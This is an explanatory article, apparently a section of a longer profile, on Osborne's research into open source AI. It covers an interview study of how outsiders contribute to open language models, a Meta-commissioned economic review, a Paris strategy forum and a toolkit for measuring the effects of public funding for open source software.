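Openness also creates a risk that auditing cannot remove. If testers discover that a closed model helps people commit crimes, the company can change it or shut it down, but once a company has published a model's weights, people with copies can go on using them. White and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot withdraw access to an open model or monitor its use, and list disinformation and illegal content among the dangers. They cite a 2024 review by Eiras and colleagues, which concluded that the benefits of open models outweigh the risks. Models have become far more capable since then, so that conclusion may no longer hold.

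Osborne has no known answer of his own to this objection. He did not discuss it in the interview, and the paper he co-wrote calls balancing benefits and risks "a critical challenge" without saying how to do it. He and his co-authors put AI safety outside the framework's scope, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The Initiative also treats safety as a separate discussion.

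Under the framework Osborne helped write, a model is not open if its licence forbids harmful uses. This excludes BigScience's language model, BLOOM, even though Osborne praises BigScience for its openness and community-led approach. Such licence terms probably do little to stop people who intend harm. Without them, developers who want their model to count as open have to deal with misuse before release, by testing the model carefully and withholding the weights if it is too dangerous.

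## What has Osborne found and recommended beyond the doctorate?

Osborne's largest study since his doctorate found that outsiders play little part in the initial training of an open language model, but can contribute a great deal once its weights are public. He and his co-authors recommend that governments pay for the computing power, data and software these projects depend on, and require publicly funded teams to release their work under open licences. He also co-wrote a review of open source AI's economic effects for Meta, reported on a strategy forum in Paris, and helped design a toolkit for governments that fund open source software.

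### How outsiders help build language models

Osborne's study of the Hugging Face Hub missed most of what happens before a team uploads a model. To study that earlier work, Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. The projects ranged from Meta's Llama to Masakhane, a grassroots network for African languages. The researchers used "open" loosely to include models with restrictive licences.

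They started from a list of 250 heavily downloaded language models on the Hub. It contained no community-run projects, so they added some they already knew about, and 11 of the 17 interviewees came from the added projects. This is a good way to find different kinds of collaboration, but it can't show how common each kind is. One of the four authors works for Hugging Face, which developed one of the models and coordinated another of the projects.

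The interviewees described working with outsiders in six areas.

| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Models | EleutherAI volunteers and Hugging Face staff wrote the code for Meta's first Llama model in Hugging Face's library |
| Data | BAAI, a Chinese research institute, released a set of training examples, and within three months outsiders had used it in over 130 models |
| Software | The National Library of Norway and Hugging Face converted code from PyTorch to JAX, another framework for neural networks |
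| Testing | EleutherAI maintains a free tool for comparing models on the same tests |
| Computing power | BigScience trained its BLOOM model on a French public supercomputer |
| Documentation and community | Masakhane teaches students programming, experimental design and academic writing |

Testing and documentation are the easiest areas to join. For example, a Polish speaker can write test questions in Polish without seeing the rest of the project. Models, data and computing power are harder, because someone usually owns them and changes to one part affect the others. Software can also be difficult, because even when anyone may contribute, as with EleutherAI's training library GPT-NeoX, few people know enough to do so.

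Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, they train it on a huge body of text, which takes a lot of computing power. In post-training, they refine it with smaller sets of examples and people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions.

Outsiders have the least access during pre-training. A developer at AI2 said that companies treat their training methods as a "very closely guarded secret". AI2 has to agree on any joint work in advance, because a partner who joined late could change all of its experiments. The team behind Bielik, a Polish model, did most of the training itself because it knew of few other people in Poland with the skills, and one member thought that involving 300 people would be inefficient. The computing required also keeps people out. Training Teuken, a model for the EU's 24 official languages, took 800,000 hours of processor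 time, not counting experiments.

Post-training is only slightly more open. Hugging Face gave a few start-ups unfinished versions of its SmolLM model and used their feedback before releasing the final one, but most teams did their post-training alone.

After release, far more people can take part because they no longer need the original team's permission or its supercomputer. AI Singapore, for example, publishes SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. The Indonesian company GoTo adapted one for its payments app, as a customer service assistant that works in Javanese, Sundanese and other languages.

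Outsiders can also help the original developers. Two researchers found that certain rare tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) made language models fail in strange but repeatable ways, partly because the models had hardly seen those tokens in training. That cause is much easier to confirm when the training data is public. The AI2 developer said the finding led to a line of experiments that improved AI2's models. This is a practical argument for releasing training data, though Osborne doesn't think developers must release it for a model to count as open source.

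Linåker and colleagues count reuse as collaboration when people share the results, even if they never speak to the original developers. By that definition, participation will almost certainly grow once the weights are public. Most outsiders adapt their own copy, and the original team keeps control of the next version. This is consistent with Osborne's earlier finding that most developers on the Hub had no visible collaborators.

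Release doesn't give everyone equal access either. A developer at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, could not apply for a Llama licence because they were in mainland China. Ant Group's team worked on an internal site because of China's internet firewall, and uploaded updates to GitHub and Hugging Face about once a week.

### Why developers take part, and who decides

As in Osborne's study of donated software, the developers had a mixture of social, economic and technological motives. Many wanted AI to work in languages that the largest companies had neglected. A Masakhane member said that people had collected African language data for years, but African universities often couldn't afford it, so the group made its own. Cohere for AI, the non-profit arm of the start-up Cohere, recruited more than 3,000 contributors to Aya, a project that aimed to cover 101 languages. Speakers of neglected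 languages were often especially keen to help.

Publicly funded teams felt they owed the public something. The National Library of Norway releases whatever it legally can because the government pays for its work. Other teams wanted to reproduce a model that its makers had only partly released. Ant Group's researchers tried to recreate R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because DeepSeek had published the weights but not the data or training software.

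Developers also had commercial reasons. SCB 10X, the innovation arm of a Thai bank, released its models partly to help Thai developers catch up, since it could not compete with OpenAI on its own. It also wanted recognition. One of its developers said that if a company keeps its model private, "no one will know how good your model is". BAAI used openness to recruit people who might otherwise have joined a company. The authors acknowledge that developers may well have emphasised their more generous motives in interviews.

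The authors sort the projects into five forms of governance:

- **One company:** Meta and Hugging Face made the decisions about Llama and SmolLM themselves.
- **One research institute:** AI Singapore signs contracts with most outside contributors, partly because it is based at a university.
- **Several institutes:** ten German organisations built Teuken together, and their grant agreement set out each one's job.
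- **A grassroots project with a non-profit sponsor:** EleutherAI's staff control its most widely used software, but volunteers run their own projects on its chat server.
- **A grassroots project with a company sponsor:** Hugging Face coordinated BigScience's volunteers.

These categories overlap. The paper describes Aya as sponsored by a non-profit in one passage and by a company in another, which is understandable because Aya's sponsor was a company's non-profit arm.

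BigScience shows how a project can have many participants but few decision-makers. It had more than 1,000 volunteers from over 250 organisations, divided into working groups. Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had the final say, and only its staff dealt with the people who ran the supercomputer. Even so, an EleutherAI developer thought the project had too much discussion, saying that it was "done by committee" and that reaching compromises among dozens of people took a lot of time.

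### What the interview study recommends

Linåker and colleagues ask governments to fund open models and the computing power, data and software they need. They also want governments to require publicly funded teams to publish their models, code, data and documents under permissive licences, and to use the Open Source Initiative's definition to decide what counts as open. They ask companies to donate computing power and keep clear records of where their data came from. They ask developers to check whether someone has already solved their problem, and to pay or credit contributors fairly.

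Most of this follows from the interviews, especially the advice on computing power, which grassroots groups and research institutes often had to get from someone else. The advice on safety has less support. Apart from copyright and data licences, the developers said very little about responsible development, which the authors call "striking". But the interview questions were about collaboration, motives and governance, so this is only weak evidence that the developers neglected safety.

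Osborne and his co-authors ask developers to share tools for detecting misuse, checking that nobody has tampered with a model, and preventing malicious fine-tuning, in which someone retrains a model to make it harmful. They also want governments to support open safety tests, such as those built with Inspect, a free testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute. This is a step forward from Osborne's 2024 interview, in which he didn't discuss misuse. But they don't explain how a tool could stop people retraining weights they have already downloaded.

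Osborne also co-wrote a proposal for sharing and jointly labeling users' feedback on AI systems, to help researchers make those systems behave as people intend.

### The report that Meta commissioned

In May 2025 the Linux Foundation published *The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI*, which Osborne wrote with Anna Hermansen. Nagle (2025) explains in *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* that Meta commissioned the project to gather existing evidence. Hermansen and Osborne reviewed academic and industry studies of who uses open source AI, what they gain from it and how it affects jobs. According to the Linux Foundation's event page, *Roundtable* (2025), they also looked at healthcare, energy, agriculture, construction and manufacturing. Meta and the Foundation's research arm presented the findings in Washington on 21 May.

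Meta publicised the most favourable figures in *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025). It reported that two thirds of surveyed organisations believed open source AI was cheaper to deploy than proprietary models, that nearly half gave cost savings as a major reason for choosing it, and that small businesses were adopting it faster than large ones. The two-thirds figure measures what organisations believe, which may differ from what they would pay if they tried both. Companies that have already chosen open source AI also have some reason to think it is cheaper.

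A second figure needs even more care. Meta wrote in *New research*, a paid message on the news site Axios, that nearly nine in ten organisations that adopt AI use "some form of open source technology" in their AI infrastructure. PyTorch is open source technology, so a company that used it but built everything else around a closed model could be counted. The figure is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how many organisations use open models and no evidence of how many use Llama.

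In the same message, Meta called Llama an open source model and said people had downloaded it 1.2 billion times. Critics call this kind of claim open-washing. Linåker and colleagues point out that Llama's licence, besides limiting large companies, requires adapted models to keep the Llama name. Meta was therefore using research that Osborne co-wrote to promote a model whose licence falls short of his own standard. Meta chose the wording of the advertisements, but the Foundation had accepted a commission from a company with an obvious interest in the answer. Literature reviews are particularly exposed to a funder's influence because their conclusions depend on which studies the authors include and how much weight they give each one.

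In his report on the Paris forum, Osborne later cited the review as evidence that businesses find open models cheaper and easier to customise. Some speakers at the forum were less optimistic about the costs.

### The Paris forum

The forum took place on 5 May 2025, during a conference held by GOSIM, a volunteer-run organisation for open source developers. GOSIM organised the forum with the Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open source projects. People from companies, universities, civil society and open source groups discussed AI in five panels. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it, so *Charting Strategic Directions for Global Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Osborne, 2025) doesn't identify the panellists. In *HiPEAC Highlights Open-Source AI Challenges and Strategies at Paris Forum* (2025), the news site AIwire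 named a few participants, including Gaël Blondelle of the Eclipse Foundation and Ovidiu Vermesan of SINTEF, a research organisation.

The recommendations are the panels' rather than Osborne's own, although many reappear in the interview study. The panels asked developers to use open licences and publish good documentation. They also asked developers to build shared tests for specific industries, because companies found that models with high scores on public tests often weren't ready for real work.

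The report's best example of responsible practice comes from Software Heritage, a non-profit that keeps the largest archive of open source code. In October 2023 it required anyone training a language model on the archive to release the model openly, identify all of the training data, and let programmers remove their code from the training set. The BigCode project followed these rules when it built StarCoder2, a model that writes code. It then published the filtered data and a paper explaining the filtering, so other developers could copy the method.

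For governments, the main question was digital sovereignty, meaning how far a country can run its own technology without depending on foreign companies. One panellist said that Europe depended on others for everything from chips to cloud computing, and that an alternative would take billions and several years to build. The panellist suggested that governments invest in infrastructure and support open software, data and models, a strategy they called "openness as policy". Another panellist warned against restricting where people could distribute software or models, since countries might end up paying for 50 versions of PyTorch.

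Open models would help with some of this. A government that holds a copy of a model can adapt it to local languages and keep running it if the foreign developer withdraws its service. But the government still needs chips and data centres, so openness alone would leave much of the dependence in place.

The panels did not settle how open source AI companies would make money. One panellist observed that competition improves open models and lowers their price, but leaves less revenue for the companies that build them. Software companies often support open source work with income from another part of the business, but AI costs far more to develop. The forum's recommendation was to "explore" new funding mechanisms and business models.

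One panellist thought the Open Source Initiative might make its definition of open source AI more demanding, with governments as allies. Officials who use a model may need to check it for bias and fix security problems, and they can't do either unless they can study and modify it properly.

Deutsche Telekom, Alibaba and the Linux Foundation each gave short talks promoting their own products or projects. The report recommends that developers consider OpenMDW, the Linux Foundation's licence for models, and that companies work through neutral foundations. Osborne's research on donated software partly supports the second recommendation, but he was working for one of those foundations when he wrote the report.

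### Measuring what public money does

Both the forum and the interview study call for more public funding. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues, 2024) covers how a government could tell whether the funding had worked. Governments now fund open source software for reasons including security, economic growth and digital sovereignty. In a post explaining the toolkit, NGI Commons cites two serious security problems, the Log4Shell flaw of 2021 and the XZ backdoor of 2024, as evidence that essential software can't rely on volunteers alone.

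The toolkit covers social, economic and technological effects. According to the FOSS Backstage conference abstract *Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding for FOSS*, it draws on the experience of two public funders, the European Commission's Next Generation Internet initiative and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. It also uses methods from CHAOSS, a community that measures the health of open source projects. One of the four authors worked for the Sovereign Tech Agency, which has practical knowledge of funding but also an interest in showing that it works. The authors present the toolkit as a starting point that funders can adapt.

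Suppose a government pays two programmers to maintain a software library that hospitals use. It could measure the technological effect by how quickly they fix security flaws, the economic effect by how much the hospitals save on repairs, and the social effect by whether new volunteers join. The speed of the fixes is fairly easy to measure, but the savings are much harder to estimate because nobody knows what the hospitals would have spent without the grant.

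CHAOSS has since published a *Practitioner Guide* to the same problem, which cites the toolkit and is meant for companies and charities as well as governments. Dawn Foster, who co-wrote the toolkit, discussed the guide in *How OSPOs Can Measure the Impact of OSS Funding* (2026) on the Fast Wonder Blog. She hopes better measurement will help "increase the funding to open source projects". That is a reasonable aim, but funders should be just as willing to learn that a grant achieved little.
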